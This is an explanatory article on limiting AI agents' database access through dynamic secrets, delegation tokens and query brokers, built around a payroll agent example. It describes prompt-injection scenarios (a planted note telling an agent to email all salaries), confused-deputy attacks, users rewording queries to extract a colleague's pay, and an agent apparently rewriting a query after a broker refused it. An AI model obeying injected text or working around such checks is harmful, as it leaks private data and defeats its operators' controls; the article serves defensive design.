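# Least-privilege access for AI agents to dynamic secrets: runtime rules, roles and audit logs

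## Secrets, roles and least privilege, and what an AI agent changes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a database query or a web search, and chooses its next call after reading the result of the last one. To work with company records, an agent needs a secret, meaning a credential such as a password, key or token, that gives it access to the systems holding them. Security engineers have long given secrets to ordinary programs and limited what each program can do with them, but they rely on knowing roughly what the program will do, and nobody writes an agent's queries in advance.

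Suppose a company keeps its payroll in a PostgreSQL database, in a table that lists each employee's name, department and salary. An analyst who plans budgets asks questions in plain English, and an agent turns each question into an SQL query, runs it and writes an answer. Company policy lets the analyst learn each department's total salary spending but forbids the agent to reveal any individual's salary. So a query that adds up salaries by department is allowed, but one that lists names beside salaries is not, even though both read the salary column.

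### How a program proves who it is

A program must pass two checks before it can access the payroll table. Authentication establishes who is making the request, and authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined both terms, along with "principal", the entity that holds permissions and is accountable for their use. A system can confirm that a request comes from the payroll agent and still refuse to show that agent a salary.

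A person can type a password, but a program has to prove its machine identity (the verified identity of a program, as opposed to a person), and it needs a credential to request its first credential. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call this the bootstrap paradox in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 works. They propose separating identity from authority. The program first gets an identity that only lets it request access. It receives authority to act on a particular system separately, after a check of the user, the policy and the requested call. SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running software, is one source of such identities. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list it as a candidate for agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards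 agency NIST, alongside OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens that carry permissions.

The program then presents its identity to a secrets manager, a system that stores or creates secrets and controls who may obtain them. HashiCorp's Vault is a common choice. What the program receives depends on the kind of secret used by the company running it.

A static secret is a fixed username and password that works until somebody changes it. According to HashiCorp's *Use dynamic credentials for secure authentication*, such credentials get copied into configuration files, version control and container images until nobody can track every copy, so replacing them all is not feasible. A rotated secret is a static secret that the secrets manager replaces on a schedule, typically every few days or months. Several copies of an application often share it, so cancelling it cuts them all off at once. A dynamic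 secret is one that the secrets manager creates for a single program when that program requests it, and deletes after a set time.

Dynamic secrets also have drawbacks. HashiCorp's *Rotated vs. dynamic secrets* recommends rotation for long-running applications that cannot handle a change of credential without a restart. It also warns that if the secrets manager is down for longer than a dynamic secret's lifetime, the application loses access, whereas a rotated secret keeps working. These problems matter little for an agent that starts up for a question and stops after answering it, and HashiCorp recommends dynamic secrets for this kind of short-lived work.

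### The life of one dynamic secret

Before the payroll agent can request a credential, an administrator gives Vault its own privileged database account and defines a role. A role is normally a named set of permissions given to people or programs. In Vault, it is a name attached to the SQL statements that will create a user with those permissions. PostgreSQL also calls its user accounts "roles", but "database user" is clearer. In the configuration shown in HashiCorp's *PostgreSQL database secrets engine*, the statements create a user with a password and an expiry time, then grant that user read access to every table in one part of the database. The credential lasts an hour unless the program renews it, up to a maximum of 24 hours.

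1. The agent's program presents the token it received when it authenticated to Vault, and asks for a credential under the role's name. Vault checks that the token permits this.
2. Vault fills in the SQL statements and runs them in PostgreSQL. The password is a random string of 20 letters and digits. The username, as HashiCorp's *PostgreSQL database plugin HTTP API* sets out, contains shortened forms of the requester's name and the role's name, a random part and the time of creation, so an entry in the database's own log can lead back to one request.
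3. Vault returns the username and password together with a lease, a record with its own identifier and a time limit.
4. The program logs in to PostgreSQL directly and runs its queries. Vault takes no part in this. If the work runs long, the program can renew the lease, and the time it requests counts from the moment of renewal and not from the old expiry. A program that finishes early can therefore use a renewal to shorten its lease.
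5. When the lease runs out, Vault connects to PostgreSQL again and deletes the user.

An administrator can also end a lease early, for example if the agent is behaving oddly. According to HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke*, revoking the program's Vault token revokes every lease created with it, and one command can cancel every credential issued under the payroll role because lease identifiers begin with the path of the request.

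The last step is the most likely to fail. If Vault cannot reach the database, it cannot delete the user. Current versions try six times and then mark the lease irrevocable, according to HashiCorp's *Troubleshoot irrevocable leases*. In that tutorial, the reader shuts down the database to cause this failure, then clears the lease with a forced revocation while the database is still down. The command succeeds, but it can only have removed Vault's record of the credential.

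The expiry time in the SQL statements is a backstop. HashiCorp describes it as a way for PostgreSQL to end the credential even when Vault is offline, which slightly overstates its effect. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, the clause expires only the password, not the user, and has no effect on logins that use another method. Connections that are already open are another gap. In a post on HashiCorp's forum titled *When watching a lease, it's not getting revoked*, a developer reported that existing connections stayed up after Vault had revoked their credentials, and added a statement to force them closed. This is one user's report, but an administrator can easily test for the same thing.

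Even when every step works, a credential's short lifetime protects mainly against theft. If a password that lasts an hour leaks into a log file at noon, it is useless by one o'clock, and the leak is easy to trace because no other program ever had that password. But the agent that was issued the password can use it for the full hour, which is ample time to read the whole payroll table.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

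Permissions determine what the holder may do during that hour, and two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper still frame the discussion. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder saw its main benefit as limiting the damage from an accident or error, so it is worth having even when there is no attacker. Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that a system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check has to update that result whenever somebody's authority changes. The lingering database connection is a small example of this problem, because PostgreSQL checked the password once, at login, and the session stayed open after the password stopped working.

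Companies usually define permissions in one of two ways. Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and assigns those roles to people or programs, so everyone with the role "payroll analyst" can do the same things. Attribute-based access control computes each decision from facts about the requester, the object, the action and the circumstances. For example, a rule might let managers read the total only for their own department, and only until the budget closes. Role-based rules are easier to review because an auditor can read the list of roles and their permissions. Attribute-based rules can fit a situation more closely, but they depend on the facts being right.

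Either kind of rule needs an enforcement point, a part of the system that can check a request and stop it before it takes effect. For the payroll table, the obvious one is PostgreSQL itself, which rejects a query on a table the user has no permission to read. Another is a broker, a gateway that holds the credential and runs the agent's query on its behalf. An enforcement point can only apply rules about things it has information on. If the agent's database user has plain read permission on the payroll table, PostgreSQL will treat both the query for totals and the query for names and salaries as authorised and run them.

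Saltzer and Schroeder described a case close to this one. They mentioned that a company might want to let a user see only some entries in a salary file, or obtain certain statistics from data but no individual item. They noted that people might still infer the hidden values statistically, and left the subject outside their tutorial.

### What is different about an agent

Least privilege is tedious but feasible for an ordinary payroll program. An engineer reads the code of the monthly report, finds the two queries it runs and grants permission for those. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a phone app, whose developer knows its purpose and can declare its permissions at installation, and whose code anybody can check against the declaration. An agent has no such code, only a task in ordinary language, and the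 right permissions depend on that task.

Their example is a browser agent told to post a comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Least privilege here means permission to open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs to read but no longer needs to write. Wiping the agent's memory of the conversation and working out new permissions from scratch is safe, but the agent loses whatever it had learned. If the agent keeps its memory, the new permissions must be worked out while its working material includes outside text that may be hostile. The payroll agent has the same problem each time the analyst moves to a new question.

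Surapani and colleagues add that an agent's reach can grow without anybody changing its code. An agent that a company approved to read one system may later gain an email tool, which lets it send what it reads. They recommend a new approval whenever the set of tools changes. Booth and colleagues still consider it an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. Galluzzo (2026) reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper by Booth and colleagues received over 600 formal responses. NIST has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI".

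An agent also often makes delegated requests, which are requests on behalf of an identified person. For example, an analyst asks a question and the agent queries the database. If the agent logs in with its own database user, PostgreSQL has no record of the analyst. If the head of human resources, who is allowed to see individual salaries, also uses the agent, the database cannot distinguish the two people unless each query carries the user's identity. OAuth tokens can partly solve this, but their permissions are coarse. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a permission to read files does not specify which files the task needs or what the task is for. Booth and colleagues raise the harder problem of deciding whether a user may see an answer that the agent has assembled from several sources. The user may be allowed to see every part, but the whole can reveal something more. When the parts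 are answers to database queries, this effect is called query composition.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Agents read text written by strangers, and a language model also receives its instructions as text. Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues stress that agents cannot ignore every instruction they come across while working, because much of their usefulness comes from following such instructions. An agent has to change its behaviour in response to a tool's documentation, for example. An agent summarising one issue may also read that it depends on another and sensibly decide to summarise both. An attack differs from these cases in where the text came from and how far it moves the agent from its task, and current agents have poor information about where text came from.

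The underlying weakness is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, let users name a file to receive debugging output. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain the attack. The compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file, because it recorded each user's computing time there, but ordinary users did not. A user who named the billing file for the debugging output got the compiler to overwrite it. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to that file and correctly found that it was.

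A confused deputy is a privileged program that somebody tricks into using its authority on their behalf. In the compiler's case, every check passed because the system checked the compiler's authority, even though the user had chosen the file. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the same failure, in which the agent acts on text returned by a tool with the authority of the person it is working for. On that view, a better-trained model is only part of the remedy, and the system also has to check whose wish a request expresses before running it.

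### Three ways the payroll agent can reveal a salary

The agent may also make a mistake. For example, the analyst asks why engineering went over budget, and the agent, looking for an explanation, lists the department's salaries by name and mentions the largest in its answer. Nobody was trying to get round the policy. Surapani and colleagues assume in their review that models are unreliable, but not that they are malicious. They conclude that a model's output should count only as an input to the authorisation decision.

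Text that the agent reads may mislead it. Suppose the payroll table also has a notes column that employees can fill in through a form, and one employee, who has no access to the database, writes a note telling the reader to fetch every salary and email the list to an outside address. The analyst asks an innocent question, and the agent reads the note while answering it and complies. But the attacker also needs a way to get the data out. If the agent can send output only to the analyst's screen, the attacker gets nothing, though the analyst still sees the salaries, which breaks the policy.

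The user may also be the one trying to get the data. Suppose an analyst wants to know what a colleague earns and asks the agent, whose database user can read the figure although the analyst may not. This resembles Hardy's story, in which the user also gave the orders. The analyst can ask for the salary outright, or ask for the total pay of a department that has one employee, which complies with the wording of the policy but defeats its purpose. The analyst also sees every answer and refusal, and can reword the question or try again later.

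A safeguard can work well against one of these and fail against another. Asking the analyst to approve each query before it runs would catch many errors, and some injections if the analyst reads carefully, but it would not stop an analyst who wants to see the salary.

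## The case for narrowing the credential

A company can treat the payroll agent like any other program by giving it an identity, letting it obtain only the credentials its task requires, and making those credentials expire soon. The main argument for this approach is that the language model has no part in deciding whether a credential is granted. Vault compares each request with written policies and reaches the same result whether the agent is working correctly, has made a mistake or is following an instruction that somebody planted in the notes column. An attacker who fools the model still cannot obtain a password that the policies withhold. HashiCorp used this argument when it announced Vault's agent features, which it described as deterministic guardrails for non-deterministic agents.

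The approach also builds on work companies have already done. Their security staff know how to write Vault policies, and their auditors know how to review them. HashiCorp has tested the agent features with sign-in services that many companies use, including Okta and Microsoft Entra. A company that relied on the model's good behaviour instead would have to retest that behaviour whenever the model or its instructions changed.

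Deterministic software can still be wrong, but engineers can reproduce a fault, correct it and confirm that it has gone, which is much harder with a model that occasionally misreads an instruction. HashiCorp's *Vault 2.x release notes* (2026) list several faults in how Vault applied its own policies that autumn. A release on 7 October fixed inconsistent evaluation that could let a request get past a rule denying it. Another, on 22 October, fixed a flaw that could let a policy name resolve to "root", the policy with unlimited permissions.

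### How often secrets leak

GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that developers exposed 28,649,024 new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Exposed secrets for AI services rose 81%, to 1,275,105. GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Of these, 14% were PostgreSQL connection strings, which typically contain a username and password. Anyone who found such a string for the payroll database could log in if they could reach the database over the network.

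Part of the increase reflects more code. Public commits (saved sets of changes) grew by 43% over the same year, so the number of new secrets per commit fell slightly. In a press release, GitGuardian (2026) reported that about 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, leaked secrets, twice the rate for GitHub as a whole. It added that people may be to blame for some of these leaks, since inexperienced developers can ignore a tool's warnings or tell it to include a password.

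Of the valid leaked secrets that GitGuardian found in 2022, 64% still worked in 2026. A dynamic secret with a one-hour lifetime would normally have stopped working the same day. This is strong evidence against giving any agent a permanent password.

### A token that names the person and the agent

To issue a narrow credential, Vault must identify the program requesting it, the party it acts for, and the task. Three standards supply this information.

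SPIFFE gives a running program an identity without a stored password. Software on the machine checks facts about the program, then issues a signed document that expires soon. The document can be a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is signed text containing "claims", such as who issued the token, which program it identifies and when it expires. HashiCorp says Vault Enterprise 2.0 can issue SPIFFE identities in this format.

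OAuth token exchange, defined in the internet standard RFC 8693, adds the person's identity to the credential. The agent's program sends the analyst's token and the agent's token to the identity provider (the company's sign-in service), which returns a single new token. Diagrid, a software company, distinguishes two kinds of token this exchange can produce. An impersonation token names only the analyst, so later systems cannot tell that an agent was involved. A delegation token keeps the analyst as its subject and names the agent in a separate "actor" claim.

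Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), defined in RFC 9396, add the task to the token in a claim named `authorization_details`, a structured list of what the holder may do. For Vault, each entry gives a secret's path and the operations permitted on it. An entry can cover a single database credential, which is much narrower than an ordinary OAuth permission.

### One request, step by step

HashiCorp offered its agent features as a public beta in June 2026 and made them generally available on 1 September in Vault Enterprise 2.1, the paid edition. For the payroll agent, a request works like this:

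1. An administrator adds the agent to Vault's agent registry. The record links the agent to one identity in Vault and lists its ceiling policies, which set the most it may do on behalf of anybody. HashiCorp's *Agent registry* explains that the default entries let the agent read its own record but not edit it, so an agent working for an administrator cannot borrow that person's permissions to raise its own ceiling.
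2. The administrator tells Vault which identity provider to trust and how to check its signatures.
3. The analyst signs in and asks a question. The agent's program exchanges the analyst's token and its own for a delegation token whose authorization details list the secrets for this task.
4. The program sends the delegation token to Vault with its request for a database credential, without logging in to Vault first. As HashiCorp's *Vault OAuth resource server* sets out, Vault finds the trusted issuer, checks the signature, audience and expiry time, and matches the token to identities it knows. It rejects the request if the agent has no entry in the registry.
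5. Vault checks the request against the analyst's policy, the agent's ceiling and the authorization details. By default it rejects any token that has no authorization details, although an administrator can make them optional while older applications catch up.
6. If every check passes, Vault creates the database user and returns its password.

Vault processes each request with an internal token that it derives from the delegation token. HashiCorp says this internal token lasts only as long as the request, so the agent has no Vault session to keep. But the agent does keep the delegation token, which works until it expires. HashiCorp's *Set up OBO delegation* ("OBO" means "on behalf of") has the reader use one such token for several commands in a row.

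The identity provider sets that token's lifetime. HashiCorp's tutorial *Secure agent permissions with Vault* describes lifetimes of minutes, but the ordinary access token printed during set-up expires exactly 24 hours after its start time. A company that wants short-lived delegation tokens has to configure them at the identity provider. Since version 2.1, an administrator can also revoke a token early, which stops Vault from accepting it.

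The lifetime of the database user is also worth testing. HashiCorp's *Troubleshooting Lease Expiration* gives the general rule that Vault revokes a dynamic secret when the token that created it expires. Applied literally to a token that lasts one request, this rule would delete the database user before the agent could log in. HashiCorp's announcement of the agent features does not explain how the rule applies to such tokens.

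### The three-way intersection

The rule for delegated requests is a set intersection:

**effective permission = person's policy ∩ agent's ceiling policy ∩ token's authorization details**

Each set contains pairs of a path and an operation, such as "read" on a particular secret, and Vault allows a request only if its pair is in all three sets. If the token lists several entries, a request has to match only one of them. HashiCorp's original announcement included a fourth set, the agent's own policies, which would apply if it worked alone, but the current version ignores them for delegated requests.

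A mistake in one set of an intersection does little harm if the others are narrow. Suppose the company has four database roles in Vault. The paths `database/creds/payroll-read` and `database/creds/budget-read` give credentials for reading the payroll and budget tables, `database/creds/budget-write` gives one for changing the budget, and `database/creds/hr-cases-read` gives one for reading disciplinary records. The analyst works on the budget and may obtain all of these except the credential for disciplinary records. The agent also serves the human resources department, so its ceiling includes that credential but not the one for changing the budget. For a question about engineering's pay, the token lists only `payroll-read`.

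| Credential requested | Analyst's policy | Agent's ceiling | Token's details | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `payroll-read` | allows | allows | listed | issued |
| `budget-read` | allows | allows | not listed | refused |
| `budget-write` | allows | does not allow | listed by mistake | refused |
| `hr-cases-read` | does not allow | allows | listed by mistake | refused |

In the last two rows, Vault refuses the request even though the identity provider has issued a token that grants too much access. In the row for disciplinary records, Vault also addresses the confused deputy problem by checking the analyst's authority as well as the agent's, so the analyst cannot use the agent to reach records that only human resources may see.

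HashiCorp's delegation guide has the reader test the rule on a stored secret. A token that lists "create" and "read" lets the agent write the secret once. A second write fails because changing an existing secret counts as "update". The reader then obtains a token that also lists "update" and "delete". The update succeeds, but the deletion fails because the agent's ceiling does not include "delete". Vault returns a different error code for each failure, so an engineer can see which control blocked the request.

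Since version 2.1, Vault has treated an empty list of authorization details like a missing one. If an administrator has made the details optional, an empty list therefore leaves the agent with all the access that both the analyst's policy and the ceiling allow. This can also surprise an administrator, because an intersection with an empty set should leave nothing.

A bigger difficulty for the payroll policy is that the agent cannot obtain a credential that the analyst's policy withholds. The company wants the agent to read salaries but tell the analyst only the totals. The analyst's policy must therefore include `payroll-read`, and an analyst with an ordinary Vault login could then request the same credential directly and read every salary. The intersection suits a company that wants an agent to do less than its user, but not one that wants the agent to work with data its user may not see.

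### Who writes the authorization details

HashiCorp calls the authorization details "tamper-proof" because altering a signed token invalidates its signature. The signature protects the list only after the identity provider has signed it, and something has to choose the entries before then.

If the language model chooses the token's permissions, an injected instruction can lead it to request more than the task requires. The analyst's policy and the agent's ceiling still apply, but the token no longer narrows access any further. In HashiCorp's tutorial, a short script fixes the path of a single secret before the agent starts, so the model doesn't choose it. This works for an agent that does one job, such as reviewing code. But the payroll agent takes questions in plain English, so something has to work out which tables each question needs.

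In *Binding RAR to Vault* (2026), Robert Graham, an architect at IBM, which owns HashiCorp, describes how a user can approve an agent's request for access. In his example, a banking agent moves money between a customer's accounts. The agent proposes the authorization details, including the amount. The identity provider checks them against its own policy, sends the customer's phone a notification describing the transfer, and issues the token only if the customer approves. Approval works well here because the customer knows which transfer they asked for. An analyst would have more trouble judging whether a list of database paths suits a question about overspending, and an analyst who wants to see a colleague's salary would approve the request anyway.

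### Agents that work alone

An autonomous agent has no user, so the person's policy drops out. Suppose a second payroll agent runs every night and updates a chart of department totals. HashiCorp's *What is agentic IAM?* says that for such an agent, Vault applies the agent's own policies and the limits in its token:

**effective permission = agent's own policy ∩ token's authorization details**

The ceiling does not apply either, because it restricts only delegated requests. In practice, the agent's own policy may be the only control. HashiCorp's *Secure agentic workflows* shows how to set up an autonomous agent with optional authorization details, and it registers the agent without listing any ceiling policies of its own. In the test at the end, the agent's policy lets it read a stored secret but not write to it. But an administrator who copies the example ends up with fewer checks on an agent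 that nobody is watching than on one that a person is using.

This also affects agents that are supposed to act only on behalf of people. If the payroll agent presents its own token instead of a delegation token, Vault treats it as autonomous and doesn't apply the agent's ceiling. The safe arrangement is to give such an agent no policies of its own that grant access to company data, as HashiCorp's tutorial does with its code-reviewing agent.

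### What the agent can do with the credential

The controls described so far limit which secrets the agent can obtain, but not the SQL it runs afterwards. Vault's terminology can obscure this, because a program obtains a dynamic database credential by "reading" the role's path. An agent whose policy allows only "read" on `database/creds/budget-write` can still obtain a password that lets it change the budget.

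The SQL statements in the Vault role determine what the password permits. Like the role described earlier, the example role in HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets management* can read every table, and HashiCorp calls this access broad. If the company sets up `payroll-read` the same way, the agent can pass every check in Vault and still run the forbidden query for names and salaries.

A short credential lifetime protects mainly against theft, so it does not solve this. GitGuardian calculates that replacing a 90-day key with a 15-minute token shortens the maximum period of abuse after a leak by a factor of 8,640. But an agent that holds a valid credential and runs one query a second can still run 300 in five minutes.

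Advice on lifetimes varies, even within HashiCorp. Its guide to dynamic secrets suggests starting with a generous 24 to 48 hours and then adjusting, which makes sense for an old application that might break when its password changes. The same guide recommends short lifetimes for short-lived applications. HashiCorp's *Prevent lease explosions* recommends the smallest default lifetime possible, mainly so that unused leases do not fill Vault's memory. If nobody sets a lifetime, Vault uses 32 days, according to HashiCorp's *Tune the lease time-to-live (TTL)*. GitGuardian suggests different ranges for different kinds of agent, but presents them as general good practice rather than measured results.

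| Source of the lifetime | Lifetime | Queries at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| Graham, limit for one bank transfer | 5 minutes | 300 |
| GitGuardian, agent working with a user | 5–15 minutes | 300–900 |
| GitGuardian, background agent | 15–60 minutes | 900–3,600 |
| GitGuardian, long-running agent | 1–6 hours | 3,600–21,600 |
| HashiCorp, example database role | 1 hour, renewable up to 24 | 3,600–86,400 |
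| HashiCorp, starting point before tuning | 24–48 hours | 86,400–172,800 |
| HashiCorp, default if nobody sets one | 32 days | 2,764,800 |

The payroll agent belongs near the top of the table because it answers a question in seconds while the analyst waits. For work that takes hours, GitGuardian recommends a separate credential for each stage and says this matters more for security than the exact lifetime of each credential.

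Following that advice fully would mean creating a new credential for every query, which could strain both Vault and the database. HashiCorp advises programs to reuse leases that are still valid and to limit simultaneous requests for new ones, because too many leases can bring down a whole group of Vault servers. It also notes that creating and deleting users can lock database tables and slow the database down. Thousands of agents might cause these problems, though a few dozen analysts are unlikely to.

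### Narrower database roles

Advocates of this approach can reply that the role is at fault, not the method. If `payroll-read` grants too much access, the company should replace it with a narrower role.

Graham makes this argument against an earlier HashiCorp design. Lynch and Panchal, in *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, link the user's groups at the identity provider to Vault policies, and those policies to database credentials. A separate tool server obtains the credential and runs the query, so the password never enters the model's text. But everyone in the analysts' group gets the same kind of credential for every question. Graham objects that an agent may handle many requests in one conversation, each needing different permissions, but this design gives it all of the group's permissions for every one.

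His alternative is a Vault plugin that reads the authorization details and creates a database user with matching permissions. For a bank transfer, that user can only insert and update rows in two tables. The plugin deletes the user as soon as the transfer completes, and the whole sequence takes about 108 milliseconds, not counting the customer's approval. Because the plugin deletes the user so quickly, the five-minute limit is only a backstop.

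The configuration Graham shows ties the credential to a type of transaction, although he writes that it is bound to the specific transaction the customer approved. The plugin looks up the type of request and the action, "transfer funds", and grants a fixed set of permissions. It records a fingerprint of the full details, including the amount, but the amount does not affect the permissions. While the database user exists, its permissions allow it to move a different sum or change another customer's balance. The credential is still much narrower than one for a whole group of staff.

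An engineer can narrow access to the payroll table by creating a view, a saved query that users read like a table, which lists each department's total salary spending. A new Vault role, `database/creds/payroll-totals`, then grants access to the view but not the underlying table. PostgreSQL will reject the query for names and salaries, whether it came from a mistake, a planted note or a curious analyst. The view can also leave out departments with fewer than five employees, so that a department total doesn't reveal one person's pay. The analyst's own policy can safely include the new role, because an analyst who bypassed the agent would find only the totals that company policy already lets them see.

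Database rules can restrict access further, for example by limiting which rows each user may read. All of these controls require an engineer to decide in advance what analysts may ask. A view of department totals won't show an analyst whether overtime or new hires pushed engineering over budget. The company can write another view and role for that question and for each new one, or it can give the agent a broader credential and control the queries some other way.

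## The case for checking each request and each answer

The company can put a broker between the agent and the database. The agent sends its SQL to the broker, which decides whether the query may run, logs in to PostgreSQL with a credential the agent never sees, and checks the rows before passing them on. Vault cannot do this because its role ends once it issues a password. Companies that sell brokers argue that an agent with a valid credential can still do something it shouldn't, and that an agent cannot leak a credential it never holds.

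### Valid credentials and bad actions

hoop.dev's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for one such broker, opens with an SQL statement that gives every user the same email address, because its author left out the clause naming the user to change. The database overwrites 500,000 rows. It has no reason to refuse, since the statement is well formed and the person running it has permission to change email addresses.

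Akeyless, a secrets-management company, describes an agent that deletes a whole table after misreading an instruction or following an injected one. The database runs the command because the credential is genuine. Permissions can also be too broad for a particular request. A payroll agent should be able to read the salary column when an analyst asks about totals, but not when the same analyst asks about a colleague a minute later.

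Akeyless describes a webinar in which Barak Abekasis, one of its engineers, gave the coding agent Claude Code a credential with full control over a set of rented Amazon servers. He also wrote rules that rejected destructive operations and any action on a production server. The agent could list the servers and restart one that was not in production. It could not restart a production server, even after Abekasis said that production was down and added that the head of security had approved. The credential itself allowed both restarts, so the broker clearly can refuse what a credential permits. The demonstration is weaker evidence that nobody can persuade the broker to make an exception, because Abekasis made his claims to the agent and the broker may never have received them.

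### Keeping the credential away from the agent

Without a broker, the quickest way to connect an agent to a database is to paste a password into a configuration file. GitGuardian found thousands of leaked secrets in such files. The equivalent file for Akeyless contains the broker's address and the name of a login profile, so publishing it by accident exposes no database password. The password also never enters the text that the model reads, so it cannot appear in a log of the agent's conversation or in a reply to a user who asks for it.

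Akeyless supports this argument by asking whether a control makes an attack impossible or only tedious, a test it takes from Anthropic's guidance on securing agents. Rotating a password shortens the time a stolen copy works, but if the agent doesn't hold the password, an attacker can't steal it from the agent.

This is true of the database password, but the agent's program still has to log in to the broker to prove who is using it. Somebody who took over that login could send their own queries. They could do less than a thief with the password, because each query would still have to pass the broker's rules. An administrator could also end their session from a live list, a feature described in Help Net Security's *Akeyless adds real-time enforcement for AI agents in production* (2026).

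Akeyless sells two protections as separate stages. SecretlessAI keeps the credential away from the agent, and Agentic Runtime Authority adds rules on what the agent may do. A company that adopted only SecretlessAI would keep its payroll password from leaking through the agent, but the agent could still query names and salaries.

### One payroll query, step by step

Akeyless (2026) announced Runtime Authority on 31 March as a limited private beta, and the product became generally available on 9 September. Its broker is the Akeyless Gateway, a program that the customer runs on its own network.

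To prepare for payroll questions, an administrator gives Akeyless a privileged database account and creates a dynamic secret at a path such as `/payroll/analyst`. The administrator then turns on Runtime Authority for that secret, writes its rules and lets the analysts' role use it. According to Akeyless' *Agentic Runtime Authority*, a query then goes through these steps:

1. The analyst asks a question, and the agent calls a tool named `list-secrets`. Akeyless returns the paths of the secrets that the analyst's roles cover and the type of system each one opens, but no passwords.
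2. The agent picks `/payroll/analyst`, writes an SQL query and sends both to the gateway through a tool named `query-db`, along with an identifier for the agent.
3. The gateway checks for the execution right, which is permission to run requests through the broker against that secret.
4. The gateway applies the input rules, which limit what the agent may send. If the query breaks one, the gateway refuses it and the database never receives it.
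5. If the administrator has turned on a feature named AI Quorum, several language models also vote on the query, and one vote against is enough to block it.
6. The gateway obtains a temporary database credential and keeps it.
7. The gateway logs in to PostgreSQL, runs the query and receives the raw rows.
8. The gateway applies the output rules, which limit what may go back to the agent. It can withhold the result or mask parts of it.
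9. The agent receives the remaining rows and writes its answer.
10. The gateway records the session, including the query, the path of the secret and whether the request succeeded. Reading these records requires a separate reporting right.

With the list from the first step, the agent doesn't have to guess where the payroll data is. The list also hides the existence of secrets the analyst has no right to use. An administrator can set a default path when starting the connection, so the agent can leave it out of its requests. Akeyless warns that the default path does not restrict the agent, which can still use any secret the analyst's roles cover.

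### The right to use a secret without reading it

Akeyless' *RBAC* defines an execution right that lets an agent log in to a remote system without exposing the secret's value. An administrator grants this right separately from permission to read the secret. The setup guide in Akeyless' *Frequently Asked Questions* creates an agent role with the execution right but no permission to read secrets.

This separation solves a problem with Vault's three-way intersection, which lets an analyst whose agent can query salaries also fetch the credential and read the salaries directly. With the broker, the analyst's role can carry only the execution right. The analyst could still bypass the agent by using an Akeyless command to send a hand-written query to the gateway, but the rules are attached to the secret rather than the agent, so they would apply to that query too.

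Because the rules are set on each secret, people who need different rules need different secrets. The head of human resources, who may see individual salaries, could have the execution right on `/payroll/hr`, a second secret for the same database with looser rules. In the setup guide, users sign in through the company's identity provider and their group determines their role, so the gateway can distinguish the head of human resources from other users of the same agent.

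Granting the execution right on a whole folder would undo this. The setup guide does it for convenience, but its folder contains only one database secret. If the company gave analysts the right on everything under `/payroll`, the agent would see both secrets in its list and could choose the one with looser rules. According to Akeyless's gateway changelog, administrators have been able to check for such mistakes since June 2026 by listing who holds the execution right on a path.

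### What the rules look like

Each rule has a name and an instruction written in plain English. The example for read-only access begins "Only allow read-only SQL statements: SELECT, SHOW, DESCRIBE, DESC, EXPLAIN, WITH", then lists commands to reject, such as `INSERT`, `DELETE` and `DROP`. An output rule can be as short as "Mask email addresses in the returned results." For Redis, a database that uses its own commands instead of SQL, Akeyless suggests an input rule that lists about two dozen commands to reject, including those that erase all data or shut down the server.

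When an administrator creates a dynamic secret in the web console, Akeyless can fill in default input rules for ten kinds of database, including PostgreSQL, MySQL, Oracle and MongoDB. The defaults for SQL databases allow only read-only queries, with one statement per request. The one-statement limit stops an agent from appending a harmful command to a harmless query.

These defaults protect the data from changes but do little to keep it confidential. The query for names and salaries is a single read-only statement, so both allow it. Akeyless describes no default output rules, and in its command-line instructions the administrator supplies every rule. The company itself would have to write the rules that matter most for payroll.

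The setup guide has an example similar to the payroll case. It uses a MySQL table with the names, salaries and email addresses of three employees. One input rule reads "Do not let the agent query salary or payroll columns", another limits the agent to read-only access, and an output rule masks email addresses. The reader asks Claude for everything in the table and gets only part of it. After the reader deletes the salary rule, the same request also returns the salaries, with the email addresses still masked. The log shows one blocked request followed by others that passed, which suggests that Claude wrote a narrower query after the refusal.

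The payroll company could not copy that salary rule, because it would block department totals as well. Plain language makes it easy to write a more exact one:

- **Input rule, `totals-only`:** Allow the salary column only in totals by department, and only if the query leaves out departments with fewer than five employees.
- **Output rule, `mask-pay`:** Mask any figure that gives one person's pay.

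This rule took two sentences to write, whereas the database view described earlier needs an engineer and has to be rebuilt for each new kind of question. The analyst can now ask about overtime or new hires without waiting for anybody, as long as the answer does not reveal an individual's pay. This flexibility is the main attraction of plain-language rules, but they need something that can interpret them.

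### Who applies the rules

By default, one language model, called a model judge, validates each action by checking whether the request or answer breaks a rule written in plain language. Akeyless supports OpenAI and Google Gemini models for this, and the customer supplies its own account with one of those companies.

AI Quorum sends each action to several models instead, and the action goes ahead only if all of them allow it, not just a majority. As soon as one model votes against the action, the gateway blocks it. The gateway also cancels requests to models that haven't answered yet, which saves time and money, and records their votes as skipped. An administrator has to turn the feature on both for the whole account and for each secret. Adding a model can catch a bad request that the others missed, but it can't overturn another model's wrong refusal of a good request.

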